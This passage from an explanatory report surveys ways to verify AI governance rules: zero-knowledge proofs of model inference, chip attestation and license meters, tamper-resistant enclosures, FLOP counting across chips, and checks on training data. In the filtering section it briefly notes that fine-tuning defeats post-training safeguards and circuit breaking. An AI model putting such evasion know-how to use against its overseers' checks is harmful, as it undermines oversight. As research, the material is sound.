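
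### What one proof covers

According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof by default checks one token, the one the model scores highest after the text in the window. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding. An optional setting checks every token in a stored reply, but against a looser standard than greedy decoding. FlashProve does not check random choices among likely tokens, which most commercial services use. If somebody cuts a reply short, the remainder still passes as a shorter reply. Solberg's account is narrower than press reports, which described FlashProve as proof that a particular model wrote a particular reply.

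Solberg works on a competing system and so has a reason to stress these limits. But the claims are specific, FlashProve's code is public, and Solberg also credits it with smaller proofs and better speed on mixture-of-experts models.

FlashProve runs the whole window through the model, and its speed of 110 tokens a second includes all of that text. Under the default setting, the H100 therefore confirms one output token about every nine seconds.

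| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400 billion parameters, 17 billion per token | About 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| What a proof covers | One greedy token by default | The whole reply, including random choices and where it stops |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 MB | 106 to 477 MiB |
| Time to check on one core | 21 seconds | 19 to 56 seconds |
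| Proving compared with running | 72 to 94 times the GPU time | 41 to 50 times as long |

The last row compares each system with a different program for running the model, so it does not show that Sable is more efficient. Neither system yet lets the rival government check the whole reply without exposing the weights.

### The paper, the formal proof and the code

A flaw in a proof system's design can make its proofs unreliable, and mistakes in cryptography are hard to spot. Anthropic's team therefore used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical argument, to prove that the FlashProve protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. The team also wanted this check because Claude did much of the work of building the system, and people can find an AI's design choices hard to audit.

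FlashProve comes with two programs for checking proofs. A fast one, written in C++, is for daily use. The other is slow, but it is written in Lean, which verifies that the program accepts only the statements covered by the soundness theorem. The two programs agreed on every test proof.

But FlashProve exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and a set of programs, and Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that all three match. Lean guarantees that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but a person has to confirm that it is the intended theorem. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, makes the same point about the recent wave of computer-checked mathematics, warning that somebody may mistranslate a theorem into Lean and so verify a different one. Dalal, who also worked on FlashProve, writes in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that an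 earlier project gave strong evidence that a paper's theorems followed from its assumptions, but that this was not a suitable replacement for thorough peer review.

Lean files make up about 95% of the FlashProve repository, nearly 400 megabytes, as 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统*. A reviewer doesn't have to read all the proofs, because the computer has checked them, but still has to read the definitions and main theorems. The team provides an interactive tool to help.

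The program that generates the proofs has no formal guarantee. This matters more to the developer than to the rival government, because a bug in that program could reveal information about the weights but cannot make a correct verifier accept a false claim.

The mathematics also depends on an assumption about the hash function, BLAKE2, which nobody is known to have broken. Some earlier systems use elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break. FlashProve doesn't use them, and Anthropic expects it to remain secure against such computers.

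### Proving a sample of the answers

The cost of proving every answer would be prohibitive, since a company would need 72 to 94 extra GPUs for each one that serves customers. Proving a random sample is much cheaper:

| Share of requests proved | Extra computing |
|---|---|
| 1% | 72% to 94% |
| 0.1% | 7% to 9% |
| 0.01% | 0.7% to 0.9% |

As with recomputation, the developer has to commit to its log before the verifier chooses the sample. FlashProve is well suited to this because it produces proofs after the computation has run.

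A service that runs Maverick for a million requests a day, each with 1,024 tokens, could prove a 0.1% sample, or 1,000 requests. One H100 could generate the proofs in about two and a half hours, and they would total 19 gigabytes. The verifier could check them in about 15 minutes on a 24-core computer if it had enough memory to check one proof on each core. If another model had written 0.3% of the replies, and every proof requested for such a reply failed, there would be a 95% chance of at least one failed proof in the sample.

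A check of a single token is weaker, because two models often produce the same token. If the substitute model matched the approved one 80% of the time, only a fifth of the false replies in the sample would fail, and the verifier would need five times as many proofs for the same confidence. That would raise the extra computing to between 36% and 47%. A close copy of the approved model would be even harder to detect. For example, according to Solberg, the top-ranked token in FlashProve's whole-number version of Maverick differs from that of the 16-bit original at only 7% to 9% of positions.

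Recomputing the same 0.1% of requests would add only about 0.1% to the computing. Zero-knowledge proofs are therefore worth the extra computing mainly when the two sides cannot agree on a secure room or on the machines to put in it. Trusted hardware, which Anthropic explores in *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, also needs much less computing than zero-knowledge proofs, but it requires trusting the chip.

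Generating these proofs has become faster. Solberg notes that a 2024 system called zkLLM could prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presented a faster method that proved a run of GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, in about 22 seconds without a GPU. In November 2025, *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* described ZK-DeepSeek, a version of the DeepSeek model in which the proof covers normalization, softmax and SiLU as well as matrix multiplication. The proof stays the same size however large the model is, because it proves that a computer has checked earlier proofs. *NANOZK* (Wang, 2026) instead splits the proof by layer. Some of its timings for larger models are projections.

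These systems differ in hardware, text length and how much of the model they prove, so their times do not show a clear trend. Solberg's comparison with zkLLM is more useful because it adjusts for the number of parameters and tokens. With that adjustment, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster. If FlashProve's cost fell by another factor of ten, a company could prove 1% of its requests for what 0.1% costs now.

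### Cheaper checks with weaker guarantees

Some researchers accept a weaker guarantee to make proving much faster. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the prover runs the model and commits to the intermediate numbers with a Merkle tree. The verifier then chooses random paths from the output back through the layers to the input, and the prover reveals only the few numbers along those paths. Proving takes milliseconds instead of minutes, although the proofs are somewhat larger.

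This works because two models that behave differently usually have different numbers throughout their layers, so even a few random paths are likely to reveal a substitution. In experiments on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, several natural attempts to fake the numbers failed. But the method relies on a statistical regularity that these experiments support for only two models, while the soundness of FlashProve follows from a theorem and an assumption about a hash function. A single test may also miss a false answer, so the method best suits a customer who sends many requests to a company that would lose a great deal if caught once. It gives less assurance to a government worried about one forbidden use.

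The same paper describes a second method for a client with two competing servers. If their answers differ, the client asks for their results at the halfway point, then halfway through the part where they disagree, and so on. For a calculation with a billion steps, about 30 questions locate the first disputed step, and the client checks only that one. The method works only if at least one server is honest and both have the model. A developer who will not let the rival government see its weights is unlikely to give them to a server that the government trusts.

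*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) builds on methods that keep customers' questions private. In one, several computers calculate together, each holding a share of the data that is meaningless on its own. In another, a server calculates on encrypted data without decrypting it. A provider that already uses such a method can give some evidence about which model it ran with little extra computation. For one pass through Llama-2-7B, this approach was about 15 times faster than a zero-knowledge proof, but its guarantees are weaker. The privacy methods are much slower than running the model normally, so the approach is worthwhile mainly for a service that wants the privacy anyway.

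### Proving how a model was trained

Training is much harder to prove. A training run processes trillions of tokens, each step depends on the weights from the step before, and the arithmetic usually uses decimal numbers with rounding. Even if proving training had the same 72-fold overhead as proving a run of Maverick, proving the 10^25 FLOP training run that keeps 10,000 H100s busy for 29 days would take the same chips almost six more years.

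Researchers have proved individual training steps, but only for small models. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) is titled as an efficient proof of training for large language models, but it proves only one evaluation of a finished model, so the computation needed for the proof does not grow with the length of the training run. The prototype handled models with about a hundred times as many parameters as the largest earlier system in its comparison, though the benchmark used made-up weights and data. The paper accurately calls the result a training-outcome certificate. It could help an auditor confirm a fact about the finished model, but it does not show how many FLOP went into the training, so it could not be used to enforce a cap on training compute.

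Peigné, Nguyen and Wang propose a way to prove the training run itself. The developer would commit in advance to a description of it. During the run, the verifier would observe the traffic between machines while the developer committed to intermediate results. A zero-knowledge virtual machine, a program that can prove the execution of other programs, would then show that those results followed from the description. It would use the same decimal formats as training, so the developer would not have to convert the model to whole numbers. They believe existing methods are impractical at frontier scale only because of their design.

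This is a research agenda, with an estimate of 36 months to a proof of concept. The estimate may be pessimistic, given how far the cost of proving Maverick fell in one step. But nobody has proved a frontier training run, or anything close to one, and a treaty signed in the next year or two could not depend on such proofs.

### A valid proof and an unwatched chip

Anthropic suggests that proofs like FlashProve's could help verify rules on the pace of AI development. Razzaq gives the example of a regulator who wants to confirm that a company's hardware is serving customers. FlashProve could supply part of the evidence, but its proof shows only that somebody ran a calculation with the committed weights. It doesn't show which chip ran it or what the other chips were doing.

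The proofs are more useful when the verifier also has a full inventory of the chips. FlashProve's measured overhead implies that an H100 running Maverick normally handles about 700 million tokens a day, so a data center with 10,000 of them should process around 7 trillion. If its log contains only half that many, the log leaves half of the data center's capacity unexplained, even if every proof the verifier requests is valid. The verifier needs evidence from the network or from the chips themselves to connect the logged work to particular machines.

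## Chips that report or restrict their own use

An AI chip can supply some of this evidence if its maker gives it a way to sign statements about itself. A chip that only reports gives the verifier a signed record, and people decide how to respond. A chip that also restricts its own use slows down or stops when the operator lacks permission to continue. Chip makers already sell reporting features because cloud customers want them. Restriction features for AI chips are mostly still at the design stage.

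### How attestation works

Suppose an inspector wants to confirm that a chip in the developer's data center is a real Nvidia H100 running firmware (the low-level software that controls a device) that Nvidia approved. Nvidia has published only parts of the design, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs how this check works from patents, the public parts of the code and its own experiments.

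At the factory, Nvidia burns a different secret key into fuses on each chip, and nobody can change it later. Nvidia also issues a certificate for the matching public key, which confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip.

When the chip starts, a small program built permanently into the hardware checks Nvidia's signature on the next program before letting it run, and each program then checks the next one the same way. The chip also hashes its firmware, which engineers call measuring it. It then combines its secret key with some of these hashes to make an attestation key, so a chip that started with different firmware would have a different attestation key.

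The inspector's software now requests a report. The H100 returns 64 records, each with a hash of part of its firmware or settings, and signs them with the attestation key. The software follows a chain of five certificates from that key up to Nvidia's root certificate, using its own copy of the root in case the machine supplies a false one. It checks with an Nvidia service whether any of the certificates have been revoked. Finally, it compares the hashes with Nvidia's list of approved values, and any mismatch means the chip is not in the expected state.

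Nvidia is involved in every step. That is fine for a bank that rents chips from a cloud company, but a Chinese inspector would have to trust an American company to have made the keys honestly and approved only firmware that works as claimed. An American inspector would have the same problem with chips from Huawei.

The report covers the chip's firmware and settings, but it doesn't show whether a genuine H100 with approved firmware is training a model or running one. To find out which program is using the chip, the inspector needs a second report, from the computer's main processor. In confidential mode, an H100 works with a sealed-off part of its host computer called a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the main processor encrypts. That processor can attest to the software the virtual machine started with, and the software can then hash and sign whatever it loads, including a model's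 weights. *Part II: Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) reports that two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are using this approach to produce credible records of how a model was trained.

### What current chips support

The H100, from Nvidia's Hopper generation, was the company's first chip with a trusted execution environment. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes what Hopper and its successor, Blackwell, could do as of August 2025. On Hopper, a confidential virtual machine can use one chip, or all eight chips in certain servers, but the traffic between those eight is not encrypted. Blackwell also allows up to eight chips and encrypts the traffic between them. A training run on 10,000 chips would still consist of at least 1,250 separately protected groups, and the verifier would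 need another way to show that they were all working on the declared job.

Support also varies by manufacturer. elsiejang1's newsletter post *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* notes that Google's TPUs did not yet have that support, though this may have changed since. Anthropic trains on TPUs as well as on Nvidia's and Amazon's chips, so a scheme that relied on attestation alone might have missed part of Anthropic's computing.

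Nvidia built confidential mode to keep outsiders from seeing what a chip is doing, which makes it harder to use for verification. Nvidia turns off the chip's performance counters in this mode because a spy could use them to infer what a customer is running. Those counters track operations and data transfers, which an inspector would want to measure. Petrie and Aarne add that confidential mode blocks other companies' devices from reading the chip's memory directly, so a separate monitoring device could not read it unless Nvidia changed this.

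Gu and colleagues also tested the protection by trying to read about 4.2 million locations in an H100's control registers from outside. With confidential mode on, only 1,042 returned any data, but Nvidia has not published what most registers do, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether those 1,042 matter. The researchers also found that some information about the commands passing between the main processor and the chip was unencrypted, and reported this to Nvidia. These leaks seem fairly minor. The bigger worry for a verifier is that skilled researchers had to work so hard to find out how the system operates.

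### What a signed statement leaves unproved

Attestation can show what one chip loaded during one session, but not what that chip did when confidential mode was off or what any other chip did. Petrie and Aarne point out that a developer can run different software that produces no attestations.

The verifier therefore has to combine attestation with the chip registry and require the operator to explain any hours for which statements are missing. Petrie and Aarne suggest a similar way to detect tampering: each chip frequently sends an "all OK" signal, and somebody investigates any chip that doesn't. The same kind of signature could support the timed location checks discussed earlier. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, assesses those checks as a tool for export control.

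### Meters and licenses

A chip that restricts its own use needs a meter and a rule for what happens when its allowance runs out. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a design that needs only new firmware. A regulator or manufacturer signs a license that gives the chip an allowance. When the chip starts or its old allowance runs out, it looks in its memory for an unused license, checks that the signature is valid and the allowance is a sensible number, and adds the allowance to the meter. The meter counts down as the chip runs. An operator could store several licenses in advance to avoid interruptions.

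Petrie measures use in clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. Every AI chip can already count them, and they correspond closely to time. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, 30 days of continuous use is about 4.4 × 10^15 cycles. But a cycle count does not measure how hard the chip was working, so a limit written in FLOP needs a different meter. Petrie and Aarne note that an operator could save up cycles for later by leaving a chip unused, and that a license with a calendar date would prevent this.

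*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that shut down or run at reduced capacity when their license expires. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a RAND proposal that would reduce a chip with an expired license to 1% of its normal performance. The proposal resembles Intel On Demand, an existing product that lets customers unlock extra features on processors they already own.

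*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes using licenses as a "pause button" that could stop large training runs on chips already in use. It identifies forged licenses as a key risk. A license system also gives whoever signs the licenses the power to turn off other people's chips, which is one reason Nvidia and China object to remote control.

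If a chip has only one meter, an attacker has to defeat only that one. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), also by Petrie, proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across each chip. Each block would independently check for a current license and stop an essential operation if it didn't find one, so an attacker would have to get past every block without damaging the chip. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would add about 0.5% to the H100's 80 billion. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors would be barely enough once designers add the protections found in smart cards and payment terminals. But even blocks three times the size would take up only a small part of the chip.

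Legitimate work uses up the allowance too, because a chip performs the same multiplications whether it is forecasting the weather, answering a customer or training a forbidden model. A hospital that used its chips more than expected could run out mid-month, and a late renewal could interrupt a training run that the regulator had approved. Licenses can be delivered by any channel, so a site does not have to be online. Petrie and Aarne suggest one-way links that can carry a license into an isolated site without letting any data out. Longer licenses are less trouble for honest operators, but they also let a chip moved to a forbidden site keep working for longer.

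Metering each chip separately does not limit the size of a training run. If 10,000 H100s each had a monthly allowance of 10^21 operations, they could still together perform a 10^25 FLOP run. Enforcing a cap on training runs requires either preventing the chips from working together or tracking each run's computation across chips.

### Limits on fast connections

One proposal would let chips communicate quickly within an approved group, or pod, but at less than 1 gigabyte a second with anything outside it. Ansari traces the proposal to a US Commerce Department request for comments. By comparison, the H100's fastest links carry 900 gigabytes a second. Like the limits on traffic between racks, this cap would greatly slow large training runs.

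The speed limit would also slow scientific simulations that spread one calculation over many chips and exchange results at every step. It would hinder some AI services too. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte each, take up 1,000 gigabytes, but a pod of eight H100s has only 640 gigabytes of memory. A company could serve the model from two pods, but it could not use some of the faster ways of dividing the work. Ansari found no published analysis of which speed limit would block frontier training and allow legitimate large computations.

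Developers are also learning to train with less communication. Startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters using machines on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. One run, INTELLECT-1, synchronized its machines only once every 38 minutes. Nobody knows whether these methods can work for frontier models, but they make a connection limit a poor choice for a chip that will be in use for many years.

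### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), written for the British research agency ARIA, proposes a more ambitious design that tracks work from chip to chip. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, much smaller processor. The system, called a flexHEG, grew out of an idea by co-author David Dalrymple and could either report on the chip or restrict it.

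A small processor, called the guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and everything outside. It checks the data and instructions going in and out against agreed rules and signs a certificate if the work complies. A certificate might show that a model took less than 10^25 FLOP to train without giving the exact number. The weights never have to leave the enclosure unencrypted, and no inspector has to see them.

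The processor does not have to be very powerful. Petrie and Aarne want it to be able to recheck the work of one of the 192 main computing units on a Blackwell chip, or about half a percent of the total. They want its design to be public, so that experts from any country can look for back doors and compare the design with randomly chosen processors. Another option is to install processors from three manufacturers and use the majority result, so that a single compromised processor cannot determine the outcome.

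For a version that third parties could add to existing servers, Petrie and Aarne favor the network card, which connects a server to the others in the building. Data center owners can already replace it, and anything that servers send one another has to pass through it. They call a guarantee processor in this position an interlock. Traffic between chips in the same server does not pass through the network card, but an interlock closer to the chip could cover more traffic if it used more computing power. They estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fastest links would take about 3% of the chip's computing power, compared with 0.5% for the slower connection that leads to the network.

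The enclosure protects the guarantee processor from the chip's owner. Its walls might contain a fine wire mesh whose electrical properties change if somebody drills through it. Battery-powered sensors would detect the change and erase the secret keys, so the chip could no longer sign anything. In a stricter version, they would also destroy the chip, for example with a voltage surge.

Cooling makes such a box hard to build. A single Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and the box has to let air or liquid carry it out without leaving an opening for tools. A box around a whole rack is easier to design than a box around one chip, but the more chips it holds, the sooner one will need repair or replacement. Operators could include spare chips and leave the broken ones inside. IBM and Private Machines make the enclosures with the best available security rating, which protect small security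 devices. Nobody has publicly broken them, but Petrie and Aarne think a national government probably could.

The guarantees are flexible because the rules can change after the chips have shipped. An update would take effect only if enough members of an agreed group signed it, such as four out of five governments. Small adjustments could require fewer signatures than a complete rewrite, and an update could change who votes. No single government could then impose a rule, or block one unless every signature were required.

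If the chips only report, updates can be voluntary, because each certificate shows which version of the rules it refers to. If the chips also restrict use, operators have a reason to ignore stricter updates. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose that each license specify the oldest version a chip may run. If licenses last three months, an operator could delay a new rule by at most three months. The designers could also reassure buyers by guaranteeing some minimum use that no later update can take away. But nobody could then fix a security flaw in that guaranteed minimum without the owner's cooperation.

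### Counting FLOP across many chips

Petrie and Aarne examine in detail a limit on the total FLOP used to produce a model. Adding up running totals as chips exchange data would count some work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends back its result with a running total of 3,000. If A adds this total to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips have performed only 3,000 operations.

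In the proposed solution, each interlock keeps a log with a separate entry for every chip whose work could have affected its data. The chips start by switching off and on again to clear their memory, and each interlock gives its chip a new identity and a count of zero. Every message between chips begins with a copy of the sender's log. The receiver adds any chips missing from its own log and keeps the higher count for those already listed.

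| Event | Log at chip A | Log at chip B |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 0 |
| B performs 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |

The entries in A's final log add up to the correct total of 3,000. Each entry takes about 28 bytes, so a log for a million chips takes about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips exchange in training. When a model leaves the cluster, a signed copy of its log can go with it.

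Data from outside the cluster has no log and might contain the results of an earlier training run. The interlock therefore records a hash of the data, and an auditor later confirms either that people produced it or that it is at least several months old. Petrie and Aarne calculate that, with a cap of 10^26 FLOP per job and a three-month delay, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 FLOP in stages. Unexplained data could enter freely as long as the total stayed small.

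The method gives an upper limit on the work that could have influenced a model, so it sometimes overcounts. If a chip serves customers in the morning and joins a training run in the afternoon without restarting, the morning's work counts toward the model. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that the method may also miss work whose results a chip never sends, such as failed attempts to generate reasoning for training. This gap could become significant because reinforcement learning produces many failed attempts. The method also assumes that the interlock can count its own chip's operations accurately, which is not easy on current chips in confidential mode.

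### What exists and how long the rest would take

Ansari's survey, from April 2026, rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Some have different ratings for a simple version and a stronger one. The ratings are one researcher's judgment of the published literature, but they are a useful guide:

| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud providers' usage records, power monitoring, inspections, export controls |
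| Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks by software, chip registries, attestation with commercial features |
| Needs research and has no working prototype | FLOP meters on chips, attestation that can resist a government, flexHEGs, off-switches, licenses enforced by hardware |
| Speculative | Connection limits built into chips, training runs that need several parties' approval to start |

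One rating is partly out of date. Ansari writes that confidential computing on GPUs does not support several chips at once, but Nvidia's white paper had described support for eight chips the previous August. This does not affect the main finding that a treaty between rivals would depend most on the least ready mechanisms.

Ansari takes the timeline from an earlier report by Aarne, Fist and Withers, which estimated that chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms and another 4 years to get them into widespread use. If the companies had started in April 2026, they would reach that point between late 2031 and 2034. Petrie and Aarne estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years for features built into new chips, including the time until older chips no longer matter for frontier AI. Firmware changes or added parts might take only two to four years if they fit existing servers easily.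 Petrie and Aarne aimed for large-scale deployment by 2027, which now looks unachievable.

These delays matter because governments can require new features only while a few companies in a few countries still make nearly all advanced chips. Ansari estimates that this leverage will have eroded by about 2032 in the pessimistic case and 2036 in the optimistic one. By then, better algorithms will also let developers do much more within any fixed FLOP limit, so the meters will need an adjustable limit, which is a good argument for the flexible design.

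Ansari reports that, as of April 2026, nobody had manufactured a flexHEG or Petrie's off-switch blocks, or tested either against physical attack. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype, however, which measures a chip's power use from outside. In September 2026, the company OPAQUE published a standard for tying a model's weights to approved hardware, but its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips, according to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026). In November, AMD introduced programmable chips with a second layer of silicon bonded across the back, and a chip won't start if somebody removes or tampers with that layer, according to *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026). These are not AI accelerators, and AMD is selling them for uses such as defense, finance and data center networking.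 But Petrie and Aarne had suggested using programmable chips as guarantee processors, partly because outsiders can audit how they are configured, so AMD's product may bring that part of the design closer to being built.

### When the owner is the party being checked

Researchers with physical access to the machines have broken commercial trusted execution environments. Nvidia's confidential mode is not designed to stop sophisticated physical attacks, according to the company's white paper. Cloud customers may accept this risk because the cloud company has a reputation to protect and little reason to attack its own hardware. Under a treaty, however, the owner of the chips has a reason to cheat. It also keeps the chips in its own building for years, and a government has laboratories that can take them apart.

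Ansari argues that the protections do not need to be perfect. A company will usually comply if cheating costs more than complying. A government can probably defeat the protections on one chip, but a large training run needs thousands, and altering them one by one would be slow and expensive. Ansari therefore proposes making chips tamper-evident, so that a government that opened them would leave traces an inspector could find later. Nuclear inspectors work on a similar principle. As with the registry checks, a small random sample would probably expose tampering with thousands of chips, provided the traces were visible. Ansari considers a back door added during design or manufacture a more serious danger, because it would be in every chip.

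This argument is convincing for chips that only report their use but weaker for chips that restrict it, because a government that openly leaves a treaty does not care whether inspectors find broken seals. Petrie and Aarne conclude that a guarantee about future use requires an enclosure that disables the chip before anyone can get around the rules. Even such an enclosure would not restrict a country that can make its own chips without one.

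Efforts to detect tampering can start with simple equipment. Petrie and Aarne suggest the seals and round-the-clock cameras that inspectors use for nuclear material, and most data centers already have cameras. Because some Cold War seals turned out to be breakable, they recommend using several kinds of protection at once. Technicians would also need strict rules for repairs, or a government could disguise tampering as maintenance. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing methods to AI data centers would take 2 to 10 person-years, which is very little given how many other checks could use them.

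Other evidence can reveal a false report from a chip whose protections have failed. To hide a false report, an operator would have to make the chip's reports match its power use, its network traffic and the results of repeated work, and keep its own engineers quiet. Petrie and Aarne think attested software is probably not secure against a government with unrestricted access. They think it may still be good enough for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break into its own chips. Between countries, they would combine it with seals, extra sensors and intelligence agencies until better hardware is ready. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that inspections and other simple methods could make flexHEGs unnecessary if the most important governments trust each other enough.

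## Limiting which data a system can reach

Limits on data need their own checks because a meter on a chip doesn't show whether a system is processing a cookbook or a hospital's patient records. Information can reach a model at three stages. The model may learn it in training, a user may put it in the prompt, or an agent (a model that can use tools such as search and email) may fetch it. A rule that covers one stage does not restrict the others. For example, a developer could keep dangerous virology out of the training data and then give the finished model a search tool that finds it.

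### Proving which data trained a model

An auditor who wants to know what data went into a model usually has to trust the developer's account. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to check it. The method builds on proof-of-learning, in which the developer saves copies of the weights during training. Proof-of-learning only has to catch cheaters who use less computation than the original training run, but a developer hiding forbidden data might be willing to use much more.

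Under their method, the developer has to fix the dataset before training. The developer hashes every item and combines the hashes into a seed, which determines both the model's starting weights and the order in which it sees the data. Changing one item would change the whole order, so the developer can't train on one dataset and later look for an innocuous one that fits the saved weights.

The auditor then looks for signs of memory. A model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it. For each item the auditor calculates

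memorization = average loss on text kept out of training − loss on this item

This number should jump at the first saved copy after the model trained on the item, then slowly fall. If the developer invented a saved copy, or skipped data it claims to have used, the jump is missing or too small. Checking 1% of the items takes about 1.3% as much computing as the training run. The auditor can also repeat any stretch of training that looks suspicious.

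Choi and colleagues tried this on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and on public models with up to a billion parameters. The jump was clearer in the larger models. The tests detected records spliced together from two runs, and cases where the developer had left even a small part of the listed data out of training.

These checks work much less well when the developer used data that it did not list, because the auditor can't test a model's memory of a text the auditor has never seen. Repeating the right stretch of training would reveal the extra data, and an unusually large change in the weights may show where to look. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition in a few places would escape detection. The smallest addition they tested was 5% of one of the 18 stretches in their run, or about 25 million tokens. In a run of 15 trillion tokens divided the same way, 5% of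 a stretch would be about 42 billion tokens. A treaty that kept certain biological sequences out of training sets would apply to far smaller amounts of data.

The method also fails for reinforcement learning, where the model's own attempts become training data that nobody can list in advance. And it requires the auditor to see the data and the weights, which a developer would not show to a rival government.

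Later work uses zero-knowledge proofs to keep both private. *ZKPROV* (2025) ties a model's response to the dataset the model was trained on, and generates a proof in less than a second. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) ties proofs of fine-tuning to records of where the data came from and to rules about its use. Nobody has done anything similar for a frontier training run.

Even a perfect proof that a developer used a certain dataset is of little use if nobody knows what the dataset contains. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* cites an audit of widely used collections that found licensing and attribution records were often missing or ambiguous. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey, adds that the major developers keep the origins of their data secret and need far more data than people could check by hand.

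### Leaving hazardous material out

Proving that a dataset contained nothing hazardous does not show how much safer the model is. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens per model. By the standard formula, each model took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP to train, less than 1/400 of the European threshold.

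The filter used a list of terms that another model had drawn from 24,453 documents on biology with possible weapons uses. The strong version removed every document containing at least two of the terms, or 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A weaker version sent the flagged documents from the final stage to a small classifier and kept those it judged harmless, which reduced the share removed from that stage to 4.96%. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

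O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with multiple-choice questions on harmless facts related to weapons, but did not measure whether anyone could build a weapon with the models. They found that always picking the longest answer scored 46%, so they dropped the questions that models could answer from the options alone and added a test in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that test, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not seem to harm their unrelated abilities.

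The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning meant to restore the knowledge. They remained resistant through 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

Filtering did not, however, stop models from using material supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had a model write a question about each that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. Given the abstracts, both the filtered and unfiltered models answered well. Circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its internal processing of hazardous text breaks down, did stop models from using the abstracts. But every defense failed when an attacker fine-tuned the model before supplying the text.

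This weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its model's weights on its own servers. The company could train one filtered model and let only trusted users connect it to a database of the sensitive material. But if anyone can download the model, the company cannot control what goes into the prompt.

The main gap in Choi and colleagues' method is that it would probably miss a secret addition of a few hundred million tokens to a large training run. Filtering partly makes up for this, since the fine-tuning results suggest that such an addition might not teach the model much. I would not base a treaty on these results, because larger models may learn more from the same text.

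### Services that promise to forget

Once a model is in use, people send it their own data, which the company running it could keep. Apple, Google and Meta each offer a service that they say prevents even their own staff from reading what users send. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Meta's Private Processing, announced in 2025, performs tasks such as summarizing unread WhatsApp messages. Google's Private AI Compute followed in November 2025 and runs Gemini models for features on Pixel phones.

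All three rely on attestation. Before an iPhone sends a request, it checks that the server is running software listed in a public log, and encrypts the request so that only such a server can read it. Another company relays the request and hides the user's internet address, which makes it hard to send a particular person's data to a compromised server.

| | Promise about stored data | What outsiders can inspect | What users still have to trust |
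|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Used only to answer the request, then deleted | Software images, some source code, a test version that runs on a Mac | Apple's chips, keys and phones |
| Google | Discarded when the session ends | At launch, mainly a technical brief and an outside security review | Google's chips, software and phones |
| Meta | No access to messages after the session | Hashes of the software in a log kept by another company, outside security reviews | AMD's and Nvidia's chips, the WhatsApp app |

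If a server really deletes the data, nobody can add it to a later training set. This protection is stronger than the "zero data retention" contracts described earlier, which depend on the company keeping its word. But in each case the company that makes the promise also supplies the phone or app that checks it. NCC Group, the security firm that reviewed Google's service, concluded that it protected users' data well unless Google as an organization decided to expose it. That may be enough for a customer worried about a curious employee or a hacker, but it would not satisfy a rival government that suspects Google itself.

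Apple's approach comes closest to what an outside verifier would want, because researchers can examine the same software that the servers run. It still depends on Apple's hardware, which has the physical weaknesses described in the previous section.

### Computing on data the machine cannot read

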